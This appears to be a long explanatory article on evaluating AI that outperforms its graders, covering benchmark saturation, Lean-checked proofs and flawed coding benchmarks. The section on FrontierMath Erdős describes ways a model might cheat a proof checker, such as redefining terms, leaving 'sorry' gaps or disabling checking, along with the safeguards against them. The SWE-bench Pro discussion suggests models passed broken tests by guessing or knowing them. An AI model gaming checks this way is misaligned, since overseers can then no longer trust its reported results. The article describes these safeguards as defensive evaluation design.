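# Evaluating AI systems that exceed human expertise: functional correctness, AI judges and comparative evaluation

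## What changes when an AI system outperforms the people who grade it?

For most of AI's history, developers evaluated systems by comparing their output with the judgments of people who could do the task themselves. They considered a fraud-detection model good when its verdicts matched those of fraud analysts, and a diagnostic model good when its recommendations matched those of experienced doctors. This method assumes that the expert is right whenever the expert and the system disagree. Once a system does the task better than the expert, developers can no longer tell from a disagreement whether the system or the expert is wrong.

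Experts do not have to be present when a model is evaluated. Analysts can label each transaction in a past set as fraudulent or honest once, and those labels can be used to evaluate any number of later models. Such labels are the usual form of *ground truth*, the answers or scores that an evaluation takes as correct. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them, which lets developers compare many systems. Most benchmarks use *pointwise evaluation*, which scores each output without reference to other outputs.

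Labels are only as accurate as the people who made them. Suppose analysts label 100 transactions and get 95 right. A model that gets all 100 right will score 95, while a model that reproduces every label, including the five wrong ones, will score 100. Those five errors hardly mattered when the best models got 70 right, but when the best models get 96 or 97 right, the score can easily rank them in the wrong order.

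### Two ways to run out of experts

In the 2025 ACM Queue article *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, the engineer and writer Chip Huyen gives two reasons why expert judgment stops working. First, experts may be too expensive, too slow or unavailable, which is often why people turned to AI. Second, checking the work can take an expert longer than doing it. A gibberish summary of a book is easy to reject, but to judge a coherent one, the grader may have to read the book. Labels made in advance suit tasks like fraud detection, where a transaction is either fraudulent or not, but they help less with the many open-ended tasks that people now give to AI, such as summarizing a book, because nobody can write down every good answer.

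Expert grading still works, but it takes a lot of specialists' time. In October 2026 First Proof (2026), a non-profit project that tests AI on research mathematics, brought thirty reviewers together at Carnegie Mellon University for two days to grade five systems on ten problems. That is up to sixty person-days for at most fifty solutions, which the reviewers marked for correctness, clarity and credit to earlier work. The best system got nine of the ten problems right. The organisers had also made grading easier by choosing only problems that people had already solved, with solutions of at most 12 pages.

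Huyen's other reason is that even when experts are available, they may be worse than the system. She recalls that in September 2024 the mathematician Terence Tao compared OpenAI's o1 to "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student". She adds that people joked about who would be left to assess later models if this one already needed one of the field's best minds.

Superhuman performance can still be easy to measure, though. The ARC Prize foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzle environments. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation compared OpenAI's model with a *human baseline*, the measured performance of people on the same task. With supporting software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96.0% of the levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Counting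 actions takes no expertise, so the evaluators did not have to be better at the puzzles than Astra. Measurement becomes harder on tasks where it has relied on human judgment.

Researchers who train AI systems use the term *scalable oversight* for the same problem, supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at a task. Training depends on evaluation because developers can't reward good outputs unless they can tell them from bad ones. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, add that two problems tend to arise together. Each human judgment takes more work as models reason at greater length and act over more steps, and graders may need a model's help to find errors at all as tasks approach or exceed expert difficulty.

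### How fast a standard can run out: FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath is a benchmark of original mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) traces its history in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). Epoch and more than 60 mathematicians wrote the questions because leading models had become hard to tell apart on older tests. When the benchmark was released in November 2024, those models got under 2% right. The mathematician Terence Tao thought the hardest tier might remain too difficult for AI for several years. In July 2025, with reasoning models' scores already rising, Epoch added a harder tier, Tier 4. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of its 50 problems. Each spent weeks on a piece of research, then condensed the result into a question whose answer a computer could check.

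In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the model may reason at length and run Python code before submitting a short program that returns its answer, usually a number or a formula. It gets one point if the answer matches the mathematicians' own and none otherwise.

QbitAI reported that the best score at launch was about 5%. Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, put it at 6.3%, for OpenAI's o4-mini; on a set this small, the two figures differ by less than one problem. Epoch suggested at the time, on its page of sample problems, that some of the questions might remain unsolved by AI for decades. The record later stood at 19%. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro then solved 15 of the 48 unpublished problems, or 31%. GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38%. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected set of 43 problems.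 On that set, QbitAI reports scores of 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 90.2% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and, in September 2026, fourteen months after the launch, 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra also solved the one problem that no model had solved before.

The first and last scores in that climb are not quite comparable. Epoch corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed seven more, so even a flawless solver would probably have lost marks on the first version, and some of the leap from 38% to 83% must come from the repairs. Astra's score is also OpenAI's own figure, which the company rounds up to 98% in *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, had access to 28 of the 48 problems, with their solutions. That access did not visibly raise earlier scores, since GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and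 55% of those it could not. Together, these caveats explain only a small part of the climb.

A benchmark is *saturated* when the best systems score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. Huyen sets the bar at a perfect score. Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated slightly short of that, when every problem had been solved at least once by some model. Benchmarks have saturated quickly before. GLUE, a test of language understanding from 2018, lasted about a year before its makers had to replace it, but many people could write harder questions than GLUE's. Replacing Tier 4 on the same plan would need mathematicians to write questions that the models cannot solve but whose answers the mathematicians know, and each problem in the last such set took weeks of specialist work.

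An expert reader could still judge how a model reached its answer, while the score measured only whether the final number was correct. Jay Pantone, the Marquette University mathematician who wrote the last problem to be solved, told readers that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution came close to his own.

### What people can still check

When a system outperforms its graders, how much is lost depends on what the graders can still do. Sometimes they cannot do the task but can check the result. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents a benchmark that relies on this. Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, picked 68 problems posed by Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026, out of 652 on a public list, for their interest and difficulty. Since there is no answer key, a system must prove or disprove each conjecture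 in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Given $300 of computing per problem, GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68, or 3%, and the four other systems settled none. The model that had finished off Tier 4 therefore still had nearly all of this benchmark left to solve, and the benchmark's makers could score it without being able to solve the problems themselves.

Lean checks only what is in the code. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a Lean proof attached. A month later, a team under Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean code did not match the argument in the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code does contain a real solution, and OpenAI says its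 models may have found two different proofs. The result probably stands, but the computer had not checked the argument that mathematicians read in the paper.

In other tasks, people cannot say how good a result is but can say which of two is better. Huyen gives the example of a listener who has no idea what score to give a song but knows which of two songs they prefer. She also cites the paper on Meta's model Llama 2, in which human annotators could give useful feedback by comparing two answers even when the writing was better than the best of them could have produced. Huyen says only that people *might* still detect a difference when they can no longer give a score, and she does not want votes to settle questions of fact. Comparison suits prose style because preferring one paragraph to another is a matter of taste, but someone who prefers one of two proofs may be wrong.

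Sometimes people can neither check an AI system's answer nor choose between two answers. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had proved that Yang-Mills theory, on which much of modern physics rests, exists in the strict mathematical sense. The proof is 1,147 pages long, and OpenAI has not published it. A committee of five physicists is deciding what to do with it and, as Hindustan Times reports, "would like to be convinced that it is correct" before releasing it. A second proof of the same length would not help, because the committee would have to understand both to choose between them. Ordinary users can have the same problem with much simpler questions. Huyen describes a person who asks a chatbot a mathematics question, receives two different answers, and has to pick the one he prefers, even though he asked because he didn't know the answer.

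Which kind a task falls into depends largely on who is grading, how much time they have, and what the system provides along with its answer. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (6 October 2026) presented a large batch of results from an unreleased model. The company claimed solutions to at least 372 long-standing problems, but only 127 came with machine-checkable code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). For the other 245, someone has to read the papers, many of which are more than 100 pages long. The model spent an average of about three hours' equivalent reasoning on each solution, but mathematicians will probably need years to work out what it found.

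In *New Math from OpenAI*, the blogger Zvi concludes that checking is not always easier than producing, and notes that OpenAI has already withdrawn three of the 722 manuscripts, all from the group without Lean proofs. That small number may be due as much to how few people have read through the rest as to how sound the rest are.

### What takes the expert's place

Huyen names three strategies for evaluating systems that are better than their graders: functional correctness, AI-as-a-judge and comparative evaluation. *Functional correctness* replaces the expert's judgment with a test of whether an output does what the task required. An evaluator runs the output, measures it or formally checks it, for example by confirming that a restaurant has a booking or measuring how much faster a program runs. *AI-as-a-judge* replaces the expert with an AI model, the AI judge, which grades the outputs of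 AI systems. It can grade a summary in seconds, with or without labels.

*Comparative evaluation* sets systems against each other and computes a ranking from the results. Its basic step is usually the *pairwise comparison*, in which a grader picks the better of two outputs for the same request or declares a tie. This strategy keeps the expert but changes her task from judging an output against a standard of quality in her head to judging it against a rival system's output.

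The division comes from practice, as Huyen writes for developers who have a product to ship and need some way to tell whether it works. The article is closely related to *Evaluation Methodology*, the third chapter of her book *AI Engineering* (O'Reilly, 2025), which opens with the same cautionary cases, including the lawyers who submitted false evidence from a chatbot. Her list is best read as a set of available tools, without assuming that they are the only ones possible or that they exclude each other.

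The three methods correspond roughly to what people can still check. If people can verify a result they could not have produced, functional correctness is the obvious choice, and Huyen recommends it wherever it is available. If they can only tell better results from worse ones, they are left with comparative evaluation. If they can do neither, an AI judge may be the only grader available, and people who rely on it have no direct way to tell whether its verdict is right.

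But an evaluator can combine these strategies, because choosing pairwise comparison still leaves open who or what picks the winner. Huyen says that either a human or an AI can pick it, so an AI judge can cast the votes used to compute a ranking. The same judge could also score each output separately. Functional correctness can supply the votes too. When two chess programs play each other, the rules of chess determine the winner, so no grader has to judge the moves.

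Epoch combined the methods differently when it repaired FrontierMath. After OpenAI found more errors in the benchmark than expected, Epoch had two AI judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, go through the problems and flag the doubtful ones. Mathematicians then reviewed those one by one to correct the answers that a computer would use to mark the next AI systems.

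## How can a result be tested when no person could have produced it?

Functional correctness can still work as a test after AI systems surpass people, because checking a result is often far easier than finding it. Whoever sets the test has to know what would count as success, but not how to achieve it. For example, in 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 is 193,707,721 times 761,838,257,287. He reportedly said that finding the factors took him "three years of Sundays". Anyone who can do long multiplication can confirm the answer in an hour, without knowing how Cole found it.

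Huyen calls functional correctness the most reliable way to evaluate AI. Developers also use this kind of check to train models. Yang and colleagues explain that a computer can mark many attempts at mathematics and coding tasks without a person inspecting each one.

### Running code against tests

Programmers tested code automatically long before AI wrote any. A *unit test* runs code on an input for which the tester already knows the right output. In Huyen's example, a model writes a function to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. If the function returns anything but 5 for 15 and 20, it is wrong.

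HumanEval, a coding benchmark that OpenAI released in 2021, tests a model's code by running it. One problem asks for a function that decides whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. The benchmark runs the function on seven cases. In one list, the closest two numbers are 3.9 and 4.0, so the function should return "true" for a threshold of 0.3 and "false" for 0.05. The code must get all seven cases right to pass, but it could still have a bug that those cases don't reveal.

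A model usually writes different code each time it attempts a problem, so its score depends on how many attempts it gets. The usual measure is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes all the tests. In the simplest version, which Huyen describes, the model writes exactly k programs for each problem, and its score is the share of problems for which at least one program passes. This estimate is correct on average, but each problem contributes only a 0 or a 1, so the score varies a lot from one evaluation to the next.

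Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, who introduced HumanEval, used a steadier method. The model writes n programs, more than k, and the evaluator counts the number c that pass. The estimate for that problem is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k programs that contain only failures. If fewer than k programs failed, there is no such set and the estimate is 1. The benchmark score is the average over all problems.

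Suppose a model writes ten programs and three pass. For k = 1, seven of the ten choices are failures, so pass@1 is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. For k = 3, there are 120 ways to choose three programs out of ten, and 35 of them contain only failures, so pass@3 is 1 − 35/120, or about 0.71.

Chen's formula is *unbiased*, meaning that its average over many repetitions is the true value. Taking 3 in 10 as the model's true success rate and calculating 1 − 0.7³, which is 0.66, is simpler, but this method gives estimates that are too low on average. Suppose the true rate is 0.3, so that 0.66 is the correct value, and one evaluator sees two passes in ten while another sees four. The simpler method gives them 0.49 and 0.78, which average 0.64, although the errors in the two counts were equal and opposite.

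The choice of k can change which model looks better. In *Benchmarks in Leipzig*, Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues (2026) collected 100 research-level mathematics questions from 49 mathematicians, all with known answers, and had three models attempt each question twenty times. The same arithmetic applies even though the models were answering questions rather than writing programs.

| Model | Average share correct in one run (pass@1) | Solved at least once in 20 runs (pass@20) |
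|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15% | 44% |

Gemini did better than Opus when each had one attempt and worse when each had twenty. Opus solved 19 of the questions in three or fewer of its twenty runs.

Which column matters depends on whether anyone can pick out the right answer. A programmer with good tests can have a model write twenty programs and keep one that passes, so pass@20 describes how often she ends up with a working program. The first column comes closer to describing the results for someone who has twenty answers to a mathematics question and no way to check them.

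### Measuring against a number

A set of tests stops being useful for comparing models once they all pass it. Some tasks produce a score with no such ceiling. Huyen's examples include the score of a program that plays Tetris, the speed of code, and the energy saved by a better schedule of computing jobs. The evaluator can measure these just as easily when the system is better than any person.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is built around such scores. A language model proposes changes to a program, and an automatic evaluator runs and scores each new version. The model then proposes further changes to the best versions. Among other problems, DeepMind tried it on the *kissing number*, the largest number of equal balls that can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. The answer is 6 for coins on a table and 12 for balls in ordinary space. Nobody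 knows the maximum in eleven dimensions, but AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 balls, one more than the best that mathematicians had found.

Checking the arrangement takes only arithmetic, even though nobody can picture eleven-dimensional space. If each ball has radius 1, every outer ball's centre must be exactly 2 from the centre of the middle ball, and no two outer centres may be less than 2 apart. For 593 outer balls that is 175,528 pairs, which a laptop can check in about a second. The check shows that 593 balls fit, one more than the earlier 592, but it doesn't show how close 593 is to the maximum.

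Adamczewski and Bloom describe problems like this as having a "generator–verifier gap", meaning the solution is a concrete object that is hard to find but easy to check. Two benchmarks of unsolved mathematics problems, HorizonMath and Epoch's FrontierMath: Open Problems, include only such problems. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, this means people don't have to read an AI-generated proof for every attempt.

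The restriction rules out most open problems, which require a proof of a general statement. Adamczewski and Bloom also point out that a program can confirm that a proposed object works, but the model has nothing to submit if no such object exists. Epoch estimates that 10–40% of its problems cannot be solved in the required form. HorizonMath accepts some formulas because they match a known number to many decimal places, which falls short of proof. In July 2026, Epoch removed two problems because their checking programs could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough.

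### Proofs that a computer can check

Finding an arrangement of 593 balls cannot show that 594 is impossible. That takes a proof, and mathematicians have traditionally checked proofs by reading them. Lean lets a computer check them.

To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, the author first states the theorem in Lean's language, using a definition of "even" such as "twice some whole number". The proof then takes two even numbers, 2m and 2n, and shows that their sum is 2(m + n), which is also twice a whole number. A small program at the core of Lean, the *kernel*, accepts the proof only if every step follows from definitions, earlier theorems or a few basic assumptions called *axioms*. The kernel applies the same rules to a proof of a million lines, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

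In August 2026, OpenAI released ten results with Lean proofs. SiliconANGLE (2026) explained that a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem and judge whether the result matters.

Dishonest submissions are a further difficulty. A model under pressure to pass might try to fool the checker, so Adamczewski and Bloom designed FrontierMath Erdős, the benchmark of 68 open problems, to withstand deliberate cheating. The model works in a closed computing environment without internet access. Only the text of its proof leaves that environment, so tampering with its own copy of Lean achieves nothing. Comparator, a program from the organisation that develops Lean, then applies three checks:

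1. The theorem must be identical to the benchmark's own copy, including every definition it depends on. Otherwise a model could redefine "prime" and prove something trivial.
2. The proof may use only Lean's three standard axioms. A model therefore cannot assume the result, or leave a gap with "sorry", the word Lean provides for marking unfinished steps.
3. The kernel must check the entire proof again from the beginning, because a submission could contain code that switches off checking the first time through.

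The evaluators still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the isolated environment where Comparator runs. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI assumes that Lean has bugs, as most software does, but expects it to accept a wrong proof extremely rarely.

The weaker point is probably the statement of each problem. Fifty of the 68 statements came from a public library that Google DeepMind maintains. Epoch used AI to translate the other 18 problems into Lean, and Bloom checked that the translations matched the originals. If a statement were wrong, a model could prove the wrong theorem and still pass. But reading a short statement is far less work than reading a proof, and Bloom has to do it only once per problem, however many models attempt it.

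Writing a proof in Lean can take much more work than writing it for people. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had disproved another of Erdős's conjectures, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The written proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, according to Epoch AI, mainly because the argument relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet written in Lean. Translation is sometimes less work. For the Navier-Stokes problem, OpenAI reported that its model spent about 88 hours on the solution and 17 on formalising and verifying it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. But if a model finds a correct argument and the money runs out before the translation is finished, it scores nothing on FrontierMath Erdős, so the benchmark may understate how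 much mathematics a model can do.

### Using open problems as tests

One reason to test models on unsolved problems is that few solved ones still challenge them. In May 2026 the best model solved 44 of the 100 Leipzig questions in a single run. By September the best solved 91 with web search and code execution, and only one question had gone unsolved by every model in every round. Stump and colleagues conclude that questions of this type, exercises based on published research, have reached their limits for the strongest models. The mathematicians also had to correct four of their own answers during the later rounds, three of them to the answer GPT-5.5 Pro had given. A Lean check avoids this kind of error because it doesn't need an answer key.

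A problem labeled "open" may already have been solved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Bloom replied that "open" on his website meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed. Missed solutions are less likely for the 68 problems in FrontierMath Erdős, because mathematicians have worked on most of them for decades.

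GPT-6 Astra's two successes in the official run cost $218 and $247, and took 15 and 16 hours. Its other attempts all ran out of money without a verified proof. Counting those failures, each solution cost roughly $10,000.

Epoch also let Astra make more attempts, often with larger budgets. It solved three more problems, bringing the total to five, at a cost of over $220,000. Astra solved one of the two original problems in all six attempts and the other in all four, but it solved two of the new ones in only one of three attempts. Luck and money clearly matter for some problems. They may not matter much for most of the others, since 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining problems all failed.

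Problem 1, which Erdős posed in 1931, shows that a result can be certain before anyone understands it well. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of numbers has a different total. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős asked whether the largest of n such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2 to the power n. Astra proved that no fixed fraction works. Its proof gives no indication of how big n must be before a given fraction fails, though Bloom thinks a little more work could supply one. While trying to understand the argument, he restated it using lattices (regular grids of points), which he found more natural. Adamczewski and Bloom are confident that all five solutions are correct, but say that mathematicians have not yet "properly 'digested'" them.

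Astra's score of 3% excludes the solution to Problem 1 because it cost $405 and the limit was $300. The four other models solved nothing, so the benchmark cannot show which of them is best, just as a saturated benchmark cannot separate models that solve nearly everything.

The set is also shrinking. By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, many of them in a single release from OpenAI earlier that month. Later models may learn those solutions in training. Epoch can exclude any problem solved before a model's training data ends, but each exclusion leaves fewer problems for comparing models.

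### What checkers have found in OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

That release, on 6 October 2026, was the batch of 722 manuscripts, only some of which had Lean proofs. The proportion with Lean proofs may be growing. The early press count was 127 of 372 results (34%), while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) put it at about 42% of the main results in late November. OpenAI had promised to keep adding formal proofs, which could explain the increase, but the two figures may also count different things.

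The three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew shared an error, which came to light within a day. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), a wrong sign in a calculation invalidated the central argument of one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI revised fourteen more manuscripts, repairing some proofs and correcting some claims. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said its own audit found the sign error, but Infobae later credited outside experts. The Lean kernel would have rejected a proof that depended on such a mistake, which is presumably why Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have released the formally verified manuscripts first.

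Checking the others is slow. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, went through thirty manuscripts in his field. He considered seven relevant, and only one had been formally verified. The writing is often an obstacle too. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better.

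Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. That seems reasonable, though it is still a guess for the manuscripts without a formal proof. The advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

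Lean cannot check some of the claims about the release. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from one prompt to a single AI agent, but a formal proof establishes only that a theorem is true, not how it was produced or with how much help. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating OpenAI's claim as unverified until outsiders can use the model and repeat the results.

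Readers also can't work out how often the model succeeds from its successes alone. OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published only the results it considered significant enough. Sutherland wants the company to publish the failures as well. FrontierMath Erdős has far fewer problems, but Epoch chose them in advance and reported every failure, so its 3% is a real success rate under known conditions.

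### Waiting for the world to settle it

In many fields, events or experiments eventually show who was right, even though there is no program to run or proof to check. CASP, a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins, has relied on laboratory results since 1994. Every two years the organisers give competitors the chemical sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet published, then compare the predictions with the laboratory results. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 achieved a median score of 92.4 out of 100 on the contest's main measure of accuracy. The organisers could check its predictions this way even though no biologist could have worked out the shapes by looking at the sequences.

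They did need the laboratories, which can spend months or years on a single protein. Experiments also have errors, so when a prediction is about as accurate as a measurement and the two disagree, the measurement may be wrong. Similarly, when a very good model disagrees with an expert's label, the error may be in the label.

Evaluators can score forecasts without a laboratory. A common measure is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and lower is better. A single event is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because unlikely things sometimes happen. Even if a model correctly gives each of 100 unrelated events an 80% chance, anywhere from 72 to 88 of them could easily happen. Evaluators therefore need many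 questions and have to wait for all of them to resolve.

Waiting for forecasts to resolve is a particular problem when models change quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September, so by the time a one-year forecast resolved, the company would already have replaced the model that made it. Evaluators can save time by asking about events that have already happened but came after the model's training data ends, provided the model cannot look up the answers.

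Businesses can judge an AI system by its effect on their results. Huyen suggests judging a fraud-detection system by the money it saves, which would avoid the analysts' mistaken labels. But if sales rise after a shop installs a new recommendation system, the cause may be a promotional campaign or a new product. Huyen's remedy is A/B testing, which randomly assigns customers to the new system or the old one. Both groups see the same campaign, so a large enough difference between them is probably due to the system.

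### When there is nothing to check

Many tasks have no outcome that settles how well a system did. Huyen asks how anyone would define "good" for an essay. Yang and colleagues add creative writing and open-ended questions, where several answers may be acceptable and their quality depends on the context or the reader's preferences. A computer can check an essay's length and spelling, but an essay can pass both checks and still be dull. Huyen also warns developers against building only what they can measure, which she compares to looking for a lost key under a lamppost because the light is better there.

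A result is sometimes hard to test because the system does only part of a job. Huyen points out that it is easier to see who won a game of chess than to say how strong one move was. The rules determine the winner, but the value of a move depends on everything both players might do afterwards. Similarly, a shop can count how many orders arrived on time but may struggle to say how much one piece of advice to the warehouse manager contributed. Huyen expects functional correctness to cover more tasks as AI systems become able to do whole jobs. If she is right, some systems will become easier to evaluate as they improve, although anyone who wants to learn from a winning game will still have to work out which moves led to the win.

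## When does a passed test not mean that the task was done?

Functional correctness is only as reliable as the test behind it. The test or its answer key may be wrong. The test may be correct but check less than its author intended, so unfinished work passes. Or a system may find a way to pass without doing the task at all. You can't tell from the score alone which of these has happened.

### Wrong tests and wrong answers

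SWE-bench, a coding benchmark from 2023, consists of real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a report and the project's code from before the bug was fixed, and has to write a fix without seeing the tests that will check it. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is gone, while others check that nothing else has broken. The project's programmers wrote these tests to check one particular fix, so another fix that works just as well may fail them.

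OpenAI tried to remove the unfair problems from SWE-bench in 2024. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and the 500 that OpenAI kept became SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives an earlier estimate that 5–10% of these still contained errors, but Epoch now labels the whole benchmark "Flawed", probably because of the audit in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). In that audit, at least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of those 138.

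In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the bug report left out. One task is to make a diagram-drawing tool read the type hints in Python code. The tests import a function named "get_annotation", a name that the original programmer happened to choose, so a working fix with any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests required work beyond what the report described. One report describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but the original programmer had fixed three faults together and the tests check all three.

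The 59.4% figure applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which were ones that a strong model kept failing. The 82 or so faulty problems make up at least 16% of the full 500, since the audit did not cover the other 362. If those 82 were impossible, no model could score above 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%.

Such faults are easier to find with a strong model, because they account for a larger share of its failures. In a benchmark of 100 problems, ten might be so faulty that no correct answer passes. A weak model that solves 20% of the 90 sound problems fails 82 problems in all, and faults cause only ten of those failures (12%). A strong model that solves 90% of the sound problems fails 19, and faults cause ten of those (53%).

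OpenAI at first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but then audited it too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks by running the tests and studying failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision, marking 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and marked 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. A separate audit by a LessWrong forum member, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, put the share at 15–24%, but it counted only tasks that cannot be solved as described. OpenAI also counted tasks with tests so lenient that an incomplete fix can pass.

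OpenAI's estimate that 30% of the tasks are broken makes the best score, 80.3%, look suspicious. If the estimate is right, a model that solved only the sound tasks would score at most 70%, so the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Lenient tests can hardly explain all of these passes, because even the engineers named them as the main fault in only 9.4% of the tasks. On some of the other broken tasks, the models must have guessed what the tests checked for or already known it.

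Answer keys can also be wrong. An AI-assisted review of FrontierMath flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, for a total of 42%.

In these repairs, AI found most of the suspicious cases and people decided what to change. OpenAI says that better models make such checking much easier, and the Leipzig mathematicians had a similar experience with their own answer key. But the method probably catches errors that wrongly lower a model's score more often than errors that wrongly raise it. If a problem's author and the model make the same mistake, the model gets the point and nobody has a reason to recheck the answer.

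### Tests that check too little

A software project's maintainers, who decide which changes enter it, may reject code that passes every test. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, measures how often this happens. METR recruited four maintainers to review 296 fixes that five AI models had written for problems in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each fix.

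Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also had them review human-written fixes that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% became an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the tests.

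Whether those fixes failed at the task depends on what the user wanted. The maintainers rejected some because the code was verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which hardly matters to someone who needs a script to work once. They rejected others because the code broke something else or did not fix the bug, which are errors that the tests missed. METR also notes that the models had one attempt and no feedback, while a human programmer would normally revise their work. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so later models may do better.

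The same maintainers found little sign of tests that are too strict. They looked at 31 fixes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid fix for only one problem. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's audit, because OpenAI had picked out the problems most likely to be faulty. Also, with only 27 problems, the true share of problems with overly strict tests could easily be several times higher than one in 27.

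Formal proofs have a similar weakness when the statement in Lean is not what the mathematician meant. This error is usually called *misformalisation*, and it can be hard to see. For example, Lean evaluates 2 − 3 as 0 when both numbers are declared as natural numbers, so a formula that looks exactly like the one in the textbook can mean something else.

Experts who take great care still make these mistakes. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, spent ten months translating the main theorems of 50 recent papers into Lean. They wrote and reviewed every statement by hand, then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol look for errors. The models found mistakes in 11 of the 50 translations. Seven other theorems were false as printed, usually because the paper had left out a trivial assumption. One paper, for instance,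 gives a positive quantity an upper bound with the factor log ℓ, but does not exclude ℓ = 1, where the logarithm is 0. The team fixed all of these errors before publication, and nobody has found another misformalisation since. They began with the theorems that were easiest to state, so the error rate for harder ones could well be higher.

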